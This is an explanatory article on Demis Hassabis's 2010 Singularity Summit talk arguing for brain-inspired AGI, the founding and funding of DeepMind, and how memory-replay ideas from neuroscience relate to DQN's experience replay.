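# Demis Hassabis's 2010 talk on a neuroscience route to artificial general intelligence

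## The speaker, the summit and the meeting with Peter Thiel

On Saturday 14 August 2010, Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist from London, gave a talk called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI" at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Systems neuroscience studies how brain regions and circuits work together to produce functions such as memory and planning. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis argued that researchers should find the algorithms the brain uses to learn and form concepts, and combine them with machine learning. He also argued that they did not need to copy the brain's wiring and should stop trying to write out the rules of thought by hand.

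The opening slide had a blue swirl in the corner with the word DeepMind under it. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for 1843 magazine, this was the first public reference to the company. Hassabis formally founded it three months later. On his trip to give the talk, he also pitched the company to Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal, who became its first major investor.

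### Deep learning, reinforcement learning and language models

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. During training, the computer feeds in an example such as a photograph, compares the network's output with the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network can label photographs that were not in the training set, even though no programmer has written rules for recognizing what is in them.

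In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, such as points in a video game, without being given the right answers. Researchers can combine it with deep learning by having a neural network estimate how much reward each action will bring, and DeepMind became known for that combination. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment.

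Most of this came after August 2010. According to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI companies by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto showed the world what neural networks could do with images in a paper in the autumn of 2012. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT, followed in the summer of 2020.

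AGI was a marginal topic in 2010. Metz and colleagues write that half a century of research had delivered nothing remotely close to the human brain, and that few people were interested. Even at the summit, one attendee called the achievements of AI so far "all pretty primitive", in a passage included in Fight Aging!'s *A Selection of Singularity Summit 2010 Coverage* (2010). Hassabis later told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that almost nobody was working in AI in 2010 and that everyone thought it a dead end, according to an unofficial transcript of the interview, Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution*.

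That is a founder's recollection, and it is too strong as a statement about AI in general. Two days before the talk, Hassabis praised a visual recognition system from Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT as the state of the art, so people were evidently working on AI. But it was rare to name general intelligence as the goal. Hodson describes Hassabis stalling on stage just before he said "AGI".

### Hassabis in 2010 and now

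Hassabis made games before he turned to neuroscience. He had been the second-best chess player in the world under 14, and as a teenager he programmed Theme Park, an amusement park management game that sold millions of copies. After a computer science degree at Cambridge, he founded a game studio, Elixir, in 1998. He planned its most ambitious game, Republic: The Revolution, as an intricate political simulation. The released version was much reduced and got lukewarm reviews, and he shut the studio in April 2005.

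Charles Matthews, a Go player who taught Hassabis at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis had a plan from the age of 20 for what had to be in place before he went into AI. Matthews believes Hassabis started Elixir simply to learn how to manage, though hindsight may make that explanation seem neater than it was. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis extensively for a biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), thinks Hassabis caused the studio to fail by demanding too much from its engineers, which makes Elixir seem less like a training exercise.

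The next step does look deliberate. In 2005 Hassabis began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL). He explained in an interview with The Kurzweil Library, *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), that it "would be crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint" for AGI. By the summer of 2010 he had published influential research on memory and imagination and held a research fellowship at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit.

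Sources from 2026 describe his job differently because it changed that summer. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind, formerly DeepMind, until 5 August 2026, when he became chair of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

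### The Singularity Summit

The "singularity" is the idea that technology, especially machine intelligence, will one day advance so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the idea, predicted it would happen around 2045. Kurzweil, Thiel and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, started the Summit at Stanford in 2006 as the annual conference of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thiel funded it. The institute's president, Michael Vassar, hosted the 2010 meeting at the Hyatt Regency hotel. He told a reporter that there were two possible futures, one in which robots kill you and everyone you love and another in which you live forever.

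*Revenge of the nerds*, that reporter's article in The Independent, describes the other speakers. A biophysicist showed pictures of mating worms and squid while building up to a theory of the planet as a superorganism. Steve Mann, billed as the world's first cyborg, played "House of the Rising Sun" on jets of water. Other speakers promised to replace the body or to shift the boundary between life and death. Hassabis's title, which included the words "systems neuroscience", was underwhelming next to these, as Hodson remarks.

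Several speakers had their own approaches to building intelligent machines. Kurzweil wanted to reverse-engineer the brain and thought a full simulation of it was only two decades away. Ben Goertzel was building OpenCog, a project to create a system that could solve problems its programmers had never thought of. The roboticist David Hanson worked on machines with faces and characters because he thought people would start conflicts with robots they did not regard as family.

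Shane Legg, a New Zealander at the Gatsby unit who was about to found DeepMind with Hassabis, spoke on how to measure intelligence. Legg had taken a doctorate in 2008 under Marcus Hutter, and the two had already published a formal definition. It scores an agent (anything that acts to earn reward) by adding up how well it can expect to do in every environment a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

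Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The factor 2^(−K) makes simple environments count for more. A chess program scores poorly, since chess is one environment among infinitely many. No one can compute K exactly, so the formula is an ideal that practical tests can only approximate.

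The definition doesn't mention brains, but Legg saw value in the neuroscience route. In the Oxford Martin School's March 2010 seminar *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*, he had argued that what neuroscientists knew of the brain's architecture already offered useful design insights for AGI. At least two of DeepMind's three founders therefore held the thesis that Hassabis brought to San Francisco.

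Hassabis kept some distance from his hosts. He told The Independent that he was interested in the singularity but was not a singularitarian, and that he found it all "a bit Californian". He said anything dangerous or sentient was so far away that much more work was needed before anyone could properly analyse the dangers. That remark, made in 2010, does not fit easily with the account in Metz and colleagues, in which the founders believed from the start that their understanding of the risks made them the right people to build AGI.

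### The chess conversation

Thiel was an obvious person to ask, because at the previous year's Summit he had said that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. By Hodson's account, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak, and the lecture was a pretext for getting the one minute with Thiel that he really needed. This account was second-hand in 2019, since Hassabis had turned down Hodson's interview requests and most of Hodson's 25 sources were anonymous. Four years later Hassabis more or less confirmed it, telling the New York Times, "I was preparing for that meeting for a year." He added that he knew Thiel loved chess and thought it would be his hook.

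In the Times version, Hassabis walked into a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco town house and saw a chessboard in the living room. Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), which retells the Times story, reports that Hassabis opened by saying that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, though the two pieces have the same value. (A bishop can cross the board in one move but stays on one colour, while a knight moves more slowly but can reach every square.) Thiel agreed to see Hassabis, Legg and the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, the following day.

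Mallaby gave a slightly different account at a launch event for the biography, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. He said Hassabis and Thiel talked about the bishop and the knight at the conference, and that Hassabis made the real pitch at Thiel's house the next day. In Millicosm's *Book Review*, a summary of the biography, Legg takes Hassabis to the Summit and Yudkowsky again makes the introduction.

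These may be the same evening. Before the two days of talks, the Summit opened with a reception in a home near the Golden Gate Bridge that the organisers had borrowed from Thiel. The Independent calls it an apartment and the Times a town house. A party there would have been both "at the Summit" and at Thiel's. If this was the party with the chessboard, Hassabis caught Thiel's interest before giving the talk, and the talk helped by getting him into the party. None of the accounts dates the party, so this is a guess, though it fits Hodson's word "alibi".

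### The money and the company

Thiel and his venture firm invested £1.4m, which Metz and colleagues convert to roughly $2.25m. Hodson gives the whole round as £2m. Mallaby's "two million bucks" is presumably Thiel's share, rounded for a live audience. He says it bought half the company, a price he considers derisory, because no one else was crazy enough to fund an AI start-up whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. Thiel had reservations too, mostly about the company's location. Hassabis recalled in 2017 that Thiel decided to invest during the first meeting, but had never backed a company outside the United States and needed persuading that one could succeed in London.

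Hodson also reports that Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000 per cent return when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for between $600m and about $660m, depending on the account. On $2.25m, that return comes to about $115m, a little under a fifth of the sale price. If Thiel did start with a half stake, either later investors diluted it substantially or one of the figures is inaccurate.

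Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010. They set up in the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from UCL. Their mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. The name referred to deep learning, neuroscience and Deep Thought, the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography reports that by late 2012 Thiel had given up on investing further in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby explained this more simply at the launch event, saying that the backers wanted to know where the product was. Hassabis replied that this was the biggest invention in human history and asked whether they really wanted him to say what the product was.

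The reviewer finds "too mainstream" bizarre for 2012, but other events that year make it less so. After the image-recognition paper that autumn, Hinton and the two students auctioned themselves to the technology companies, and Google won with a bid of $44m. By the end of the year, both Google and Facebook were trying to buy DeepMind. An investor who had bought in because others were staying away could reasonably feel that the bargain was over.

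### What survives of the talk

There is a video of the talk, along with notes by an attendee. Fight Aging! also lists live blogs from both days of the Summit. The most useful source for the argument in Hassabis's own words is his interview with The Kurzweil Library, published on 12 August, two days beforehand. It covers the brain's algorithms, the case against emulation and the problem of getting from perception to concepts, but not the replay of memories during sleep. Hodson paraphrases that part in an account written nine years after the event. His account includes details such as the maroon jumper, which suggests that he worked from the video.

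The Independent interviewed Hassabis at the Summit and summed up his approach as the equation machine learning + neuroscience = artificial general intelligence. He told the paper that he wanted to create a lab where computer scientists and neuroscientists worked together. That was a fair description of DeepMind, which the article does not name.

The talk circulates under more than one title, which makes it harder to find. Hodson gives the title as "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", while The Independent's profile of Hassabis calls his big idea "Hybrid Systems Neuroscience".

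## The argument for copying the brain's algorithms

Hassabis described two existing routes to AGI, gave his reasons for rejecting both, and proposed a third that lay between them.

The first route was symbolic AI, in which people write out the rules and logical statements that a program reasons with. A medical program, for example, might hold thousands of rules linking symptoms to diseases. Hassabis complained that such systems are brittle, slow to build and bad at generalising. The medical program would have no sensible answer for a patient who fits no rule, experts would have to spend time on every rule, and the finished set would be useless outside medicine. According to Hodson, he also thought the brain's workings were too subtle to write down in this way.

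As a student, Hassabis watched IBM's Deep Blue, which used hand-written rules, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026), he recalled being more impressed by Kasparov, who could compete with the machine and also speak five languages and drive a car.

The failings of symbolic AI don't by themselves justify copying the brain, since there are countless other ways to write a program. Hassabis also needed the premise that almost no possible program would be intelligent, and that the few exceptions lie far apart. If so, researchers who start from an arbitrary place will almost certainly find nothing, so they should start near the one design they know to work. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) repeats this reasoning. It describes the space of solutions as vast and "likely only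 very sparsely populated", and the human brain as the only existing proof that such an intelligence is possible.

Legg made a stronger version of this argument in the comments under his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, written at the turn of 2010. He argued that the space of designs to search shrinks exponentially as hints from neuroscience accumulate. For example, if each hint rules out half of the remaining designs, ten hints leave about one in a thousand.

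The premise is plausible, but Hassabis and his co-authors assert it without argument. The existence of brains is not much evidence either way, because nobody could ask the question unless at least one design had worked. If working designs are fairly common, a large enough search with plenty of data and computing power would find one anyway, and knowledge of the brain would save time but not be essential.

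The most literal way to start from the brain is whole-brain emulation, which means copying a brain's physical network in enough detail for the copy to behave like the original. This was the second route that Hassabis rejected. He told The Kurzweil Library that anyone trying to reach AGI this way had at least half a century to go. The interview gives two projects as examples, IBM's SyNAPSE and the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, a Swiss university. On stage, by Hodson's account, he compared the job to mapping every star in the universe. (With 86 billion neurons in a human brain, a single galaxy would have been nearer the mark.)

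His other objection was that a copy would not explain what makes it intelligent. This is weaker, at least as an argument about how to reach AGI, because an engineer could use a working copy without understanding it. A digital brain would also be much easier to study than a living one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that this is the main attraction for many scientists, because a faithful model would let them watch perception, memory and decisions emerge from circuits under controlled conditions. But Hassabis also wanted an explanation. He told the Stanford audience that "solve intelligence" had meant building AGI and, ideally, understanding the nature of intelligence on the way.

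### Marr's three levels

Hassabis's case for a route between the two rests on a scheme from the British neuroscientist David Marr, who held that a full account of any information-processing system has three levels. The top level is the goal, meaning what the system computes and why. The middle level is the algorithm, meaning the representations and steps that achieve the goal. The bottom level is the physical implementation. When someone adds up a bill, for example, the goal is the correct total. One algorithm is to add the columns from right to left and carry the tens. The implementation could be a pencil, an abacus or a chip.

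In the talk, Hassabis said that copying the brain's circuits was like trying to understand Microsoft Excel by opening a computer and examining how its transistors interact. At the top level, Excel keeps each cell's value consistent with its formula. At the middle level, it tracks which cells depend on which others and recalculates them in a suitable order. A programmer who knew those two things could write another spreadsheet program for any computer. Someone with a complete record of the transistors' voltages would have far more data but would still have to work out that the computer was running a spreadsheet.

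The middle level suited Hassabis because the other two are less useful to an engineer. At the top level, AI researchers already knew many of the goals, such as recognising a face, but didn't know how to achieve them. The bottom level consists of facts about living cells, many of which have no bearing on a silicon chip, but an algorithm can be moved from cells to a chip. Hassabis told The Kurzweil Library that he was interested in the brain's algorithms and that the version in silicon might look completely different. By 2017 he and his co-authors placed their approach at the top two levels and described biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement".

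The levels may not separate so cleanly. In 2012, four scientists discussed in *Avoid the cerebral blind alley* whether machine intelligence should follow the brain, and Rodney Brooks and Hassabis gave opposing answers. Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that modelling brains on computers and computers on brains had led both fields into a dead end.

Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist and co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, raised the objection most directly relevant to Marr's scheme. Signals travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly in the brain than in a modern processor, and the brain compensates by doing a great deal in parallel, in successive layers. A computer has speed and almost unlimited memory, so brute force is often the better strategy. On this view, the brain's algorithms are partly solutions to its hardware limits, and an engineer who copies them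 may also copy compromises that a computer doesn't need. Shashua still expected AI to grow "in leaps and bounds" if researchers understood how the brain performs cognitive tasks at the algorithmic level.

### The method and its targets

Hassabis proposed that people trained in both neuroscience and machine learning search the neuroscience literature for usable algorithms. The field was producing some 50,000 papers a year, most of them of no use to a programmer. Where neuroscience had no answer yet, machine learning would fill the gap.

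Hassabis most wanted to use this approach to work out how the brain acquires knowledge and how it gets from perception to concepts, for which he said no good machine-learning algorithm existed. Research on vision was further along, and he offered Poggio's recognition system as a model for brain-inspired algorithms. On memory, the talk covered the theory that the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep. His 2012 piece added navigation, where neuroscientists had found grid cells, neurons that help an animal keep track of its position. He wanted AI researchers to run their own neuroscience experiments as well as read about other people's.

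According to that piece, neuroscience can help validate existing algorithms as well as suggest new ones. If engineers have an algorithm that performs poorly, and neuroscientists then find the same algorithm at work in the brain, the engineers have a reason to keep developing it.

### Getting the algorithms out

The plan is useful only if neuroscience reveals algorithms before engineers find them by other means. Hassabis and colleagues (2017) cite historical examples in its favour. Convolutional neural networks, the standard image-recognition programs of the 2010s, use operations that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered in 1959 by recording from single cells in the visual cortex. Temporal-difference learning, a method central to much reinforcement learning, came out of research on animal conditioning. A program that uses it improves by comparing each prediction of future reward with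 the next one, without having to wait for the reward.

These debts are real, but both ideas were decades old by 2010, so they give little indication of how much was left to find in that year's 50,000 papers. Temporal-difference learning also came from studying how animals behave, which didn't require examining their brains. It counts as neuroscience here because the paper defines the field "in the widest possible sense", including psychology.

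Legg was working among neuroscientists when he wrote his post, before he co-founded DeepMind. He praised what they had learned about reinforcement learning, but he called the cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and thought, "the really tough nut to crack". He suspected that research on it would be of little use to AGI for at least five years. He expected engineers to build a substitute before neuroscientists understood the cortex, and guessed that machine learning would produce something powerful enough to fill its role within ten years. Deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, were first on his list of candidates.

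In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the tools of neuroscience on a system that people already understand. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip from the family that ran early Atari consoles. They treated its roughly 3,500 transistors as neurons and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviours. They had the complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor at once, which neuroscientists cannot do with the neurons of a human brain.

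They then applied standard methods. In one test they disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped only one or two games for the rest. Each transistor does a small general-purpose job that one game may need and another may not, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Other transistors switched in step with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although their job was not directly related to brightness. Jonas and Kording also averaged activity over regions of the chip and searched the recordings for patterns. They found plenty of structure, but none of it explained how the chip processes information.

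Hassabis has a good reply, which is that this is his Excel comparison carried out as an experiment. Jonas and Kording started from transistors, which he had told people not to do, and didn't reach the software.

The reply is only partly convincing, because systems neuroscience relies on some of the same methods. Hassabis's own best-known finding, that people with amnesia also struggle to imagine new experiences, came from patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure central to memory. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the scanning technique he told the Summit had made his approach feasible, tracks blood flow and averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. A neuroscientist can design tasks that isolate one mental function far better than three video games do, so the methods may well work better on people than on the chip. Even so, the study is a reason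 to doubt that better recordings will yield algorithms without a good theory of what to look for. The findings can also be unreliable. Hodson notes that in 2018 a team of Australian researchers questioned the results of Hassabis's doctorate.

### The 50-year estimate after 16 years

Hassabis's figure for emulation was pessimistic by the standards of the Summit. According to PRWeb's press release for the event, *The Singularity Summit* (2010), Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, believed that people were ten years from being able to upload themselves. Kurzweil expected a full simulation of the brain within two decades.

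Researchers have since become much better at mapping brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the first complete wiring diagram, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. The table combines their figures with the counts for other species in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

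| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | whole nervous system, about 6,200 synapses |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | whole brain and nerve cord, 125 million synapses |
| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
| Human | 86 billion | no whole-brain map |

A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the fly's nervous system. At $100 per neuron, mapping it would cost $8.6 trillion. That estimate is probably too low, because mammalian neurons are large and complicated and people still have to correct the computer's tracing.

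A map of which neurons connect also leaves out most of the chemistry that determines how strongly they affect one another. To work out those strengths, modellers need recordings of the living brain, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to catch every signal.

This makes it hard to judge the boldest result to date. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company Eon Systems connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons and 50 million synapses to a simulated body, which then performed several behaviours. Eon plans to do the same for a mouse within two years. But fly-like behaviour does not show that the model behaves for the same reasons as a fly, as an emulation must. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, holds that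 nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, puts full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish three to eight years away and a human one "likely a few decades" away. Hassabis's fifty-year estimate, which runs to 2060, therefore still looks reasonable. Sejnowski's ten-year estimate expired in 2020, and Kurzweil's twenty-year estimate expires in 2030. However, Hassabis was estimating how long it would take to reach AGI by emulation, and people sometimes want a brain model for other reasons. He and his co-authors acknowledged in 2017 that projects such as Blue Brain had different goals from theirs.

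### Dates for AGI

In Hodson's account of the talk and the interview two days earlier, Hassabis neither gives a year for AGI nor calls his own route the fastest. The video's title, as listed in the LessWrong post *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up*, is "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI", which describes the approach as new but not as fast. His only time estimate was for the route he rejected. He presumably expected his own to take less than 50 years. The interview doesn't mention deep learning or reinforcement learning.

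In his post at the time, Legg gave 2025 as the single most likely year for roughly human-level AGI. The average of his probability distribution was 2028, and he was 90 per cent confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. A commenter, Carl Shulman, questioned how anyone could be so sure of such a narrow window and pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, strongly disagreed. Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

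In later interviews Hassabis recalled that the founders saw DeepMind as a 20-year project from the start, which would put AGI in about 2030. At Stanford in 2026 he said he expected it in 2030, plus or minus a year. According to Versolexis, when Stebbings asked whether his timeline had changed, he answered "not really" and brought up Legg's old blog posts.

The consistency is impressive if the recollection is accurate, but people tend to remember their old forecasts as closer to their present ones than they were. Legg's post is better evidence because he wrote it before anyone knew how things would turn out. It supports Hassabis fairly well, since 2030 is five years after Legg's most likely date, two years after his average and well inside his range. But the post gives only Legg's forecast, and there is no comparable forecast from Hassabis in 2010 to check against.

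## Memory replay, from the hippocampus to game-playing programs

Hassabis's plan was general except on memory, where he proposed a specific mechanism. According to Hodson, he said that the brain replays experiences during sleep to derive general principles from them, and that AI researchers should build systems that do the same. Within three years, DeepMind's first successful program used a form of replay, so this is the easiest part of the talk to check against results.

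James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out the theory behind memory replay, called complementary learning systems, in 1995. They proposed that the brain needs one memory system to record single episodes quickly and another to learn slowly what many episodes have in common, because a single system cannot do both well. The hippocampus does the first job, and the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, does the second.

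Their example was a neural network that already knew facts about birds and fish. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned that penguins swim and can't fly, but lost much of what it knew about the other animals, because the training changed the weights that stored that knowledge. AI researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. When they mixed the penguin in with the older examples, the network learned all of them. On this theory, the hippocampus stores the day's episodes and replays them quickly during sleep, so that the neocortex receives them a little at a time, mixed with everything else.

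Replay can also give the neocortex a better mix of experiences to learn from. An animal may meet a predator once and walk past the same bush a thousand times, so a system that learned from raw experience would learn mostly about the bush. If the hippocampus replays rewarding or otherwise salient episodes more often, the neocortex learns from a sample weighted toward important events. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland developed this point in a 2016 update of the theory.

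### Evidence from rats and patients

Most of the evidence comes from place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton reported that place cells that had fired together on a track also tended to fire together in the sleep that followed. Albert Lee and Wilson found in 2002 that the cells repeated whole sequences in order, about 20 times faster than the rat had run them. In 2007 Daoyun Ji and Wilson recorded the visual cortex and the hippocampus together and saw coordinated replay in both, as would be expected if one region were training the other. Annabelle Singer and Loren Frank showed in 2009 that a reward increases replay, although they measured it in awake rats.

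Replay also seems to be useful. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) point out in *AI and Neuroscience* that rats do worse on a task when experimenters interfere with replay. The evidence that the neocortex uses replay to extract general knowledge is weaker, because remembering a maze is different from forming a concept.

Hassabis's best-known experiment concerned another function of the hippocampus. In 2007 he, Kumaran, Seralynne Vann and Eleanor Maguire asked five people with amnesia and damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain to imagine commonplace scenes, such as lying on a sandy beach in a tropical bay. Four of the five did much worse than healthy volunteers. They could produce fragments of a scene but couldn't arrange them in a coherent space. This suggests that the hippocampus helps to assemble scenes from parts as well as to store them, though it isn't direct evidence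 about replay.

The 2018 challenge to Hassabis's doctorate is hard to assess because Hodson names neither the Australian team's paper nor the finding in dispute. Hodson's description of the statistics as "devilish" suggests, though only weakly, that the dispute concerns the brain-scanning part of the doctorate rather than the amnesia study. The amnesia study faced a clearer challenge in 2010, when Larry Squire and colleagues in San Diego reported that their own patients with hippocampal damage imagined future events about as well as healthy people did. Maguire and Hassabis contested this. Neither study settles the question, because both groups of patients were small and no two patients have the same damage.

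### How DQN learned from stored experience

DeepMind's program, DQN (short for deep Q-network), learned to play Atari 2600 games. The team began with Pong. In the Stanford interview published by McDowell, Hassabis recalled that for what felt like six months, and may have been two, the program couldn't win a point, while the company's money ran out. Researchers had mostly used reinforcement learning on toy problems such as small grids, and he wondered whether DeepMind was 10 or 20 years too early.

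The program had no information about the position or speed of the ball. It got only the screen and the score, and worked like this:

1. It shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and feeds the latest four into a neural network, since a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving.
2. The network puts out one number for each possible joystick action. The number, written Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s.
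3. The program usually takes the action with the highest number, but sometimes picks one at random so that it keeps discovering things.
4. It stores what happened as a record with four parts: the situation s, the action a, the reward r and the next situation s′. The memory holds the latest million records.
5. After every four actions, it draws 32 records at random from the memory and adjusts the network's weights to move each estimate closer to a target.

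The target is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The last term is the network's estimate for the best action in the next situation. The discount γ, which DeepMind set at 0.99, makes distant rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones. Suppose an action earned 1 point, the best action available afterwards has an estimated value of 2, and the network's current estimate for the original action is 1.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, so the estimate is too low by 1.48 and the program raises it. (DQN caps errors at 1 so that no single record can change the weights too much.)

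This is the temporal-difference method with a neural network in place of a table of values. Using a network creates a problem, because successive frames are nearly identical. A network that learned from them in order would train on one kind of situation for a long stretch and overwrite what it had learned about the others. The program's own behaviour makes this worse, since if it starts to favour moving left, its new experience comes mostly from the left side of the screen. Replay breaks up these runs by drawing experiences at random from a large memory, and it lets the program use each one many times.

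In a 2015 Nature paper, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind tested how much replay mattered. They trained the program on five games with and without replay, for a shorter time than in their main experiment.

| Game | Score with replay | Score without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 10.2 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 141.9 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 2,867.7 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 1,003.0 |
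| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 373.2 |

In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, replay multiplied the score by 31. That was the largest gain, and in three of the other games replay roughly tripled the score. Both columns include a second device, a copy of the network that the program uses to calculate targets and refreshes only occasionally, so that the targets don't shift with every update. The Breakout score was 240.7 with replay but no copy, and 3.2 with neither, so replay was much more important than the copy in that game.

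In the main experiment, DQN reached at least three-quarters of a professional games tester's score on 29 of 49 games. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. Replay could not help there because DQN never found a reward to replay.

### Replaying the surprising experiences

The published DQN program drew experiences to replay from its whole memory with equal probability, so a moment spent waiting for the ball was as likely to be replayed as a winning shot. Mnih and colleagues saw this as a shortcoming and suggested biasing replay towards salient events, as the hippocampus appears to do. Hassabis said in an April 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator (Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*) that DQN had replayed successful trajectories many times, but the published program did not favour them.

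Tom Schaul and three DeepMind colleagues did so in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2016). They gave each record i a priority p based on the size of its error the last time the program had used it, and drew it with probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

The sum runs over every record in memory, and α controls how strongly priority affects the draw. At α = 0, all records are equally likely, as in the original DQN. At α = 0.6, a value the team used, the program would draw the record in the worked example, with its error of 1.48, about five times as often as one with an error of 0.1. New records get the highest priority, so the program is likely to draw each one soon after storing it. The program makes smaller adjustments for records it draws often, because the extra draws would otherwise distort what the network learns.

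This version beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. It raised the median score from 48 to 106, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the human tester's score.

The result supports the idea that a learner should choose what to replay, but the match with the brain is looser than DeepMind made it sound. The method gives priority to surprising events, whereas *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, the 2017 paper in the journal Neuron, describes it as giving priority to highly rewarding ones. The network will seldom replay a large reward that it predicted correctly, because the error is near zero, but it will often replay an unexpected failure. Surprise is a reasonable measure of salience, but the rat experiment by Singer and Frank was about reward.

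### Who invented experience replay

The Neuron paper states that theories of how the brain's memory systems interact directly inspired experience replay, and Hassabis told Y Combinator that DeepMind had more or less borrowed it from neuroscience. But Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had published the method under that name by 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton's report on sleeping rats. Lin reused experiences because learning from each one only once is wasteful, and tested the method on a simulated creature that looked for food and avoided enemies.

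When Mnih and colleagues first described the Atari program, in a 2013 workshop paper, they credited Lin for experience replay and did not mention the hippocampus. They called replay "biologically inspired" in the Nature version two years later. Martin Riedmiller, who co-wrote both papers, had already built a reinforcement learning method in 2005 that trained a neural network on stored experience. DeepMind could have arrived at replay through Lin's paper and Riedmiller's earlier work, without any neuroscience.

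Hassabis had told the Summit in 2010, though, that AI should learn by replay, so it would be unfair to call the brain story an afterthought. Neuroscience most plausibly gave DeepMind confidence in a technique that was nearly two decades old and that few people were using at scale. That fits Hassabis's point about validating existing algorithms better than it fits his plan to search the literature for new ones.

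Lin also found that replay worked better when the program went through a sequence backwards, from the reward to the steps that led to it. Lin worked this out by thinking about the engineering problem, before David Foster and Wilson found in 2006 that rats resting after a run replay it in reverse.

DQN is also a rough copy of the biology. It has no sleep phase and trains while it plays. It stores an exact recording of its experience and replays isolated moments from that recording, whereas rats replay sequences.

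### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, took less from the brain than DQN did. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, far too many to search. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who would win from a given position, and its search procedure used both to choose which sequences of moves to explore. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hassabis described this as building a model of the game that guides the search and makes it manageable.

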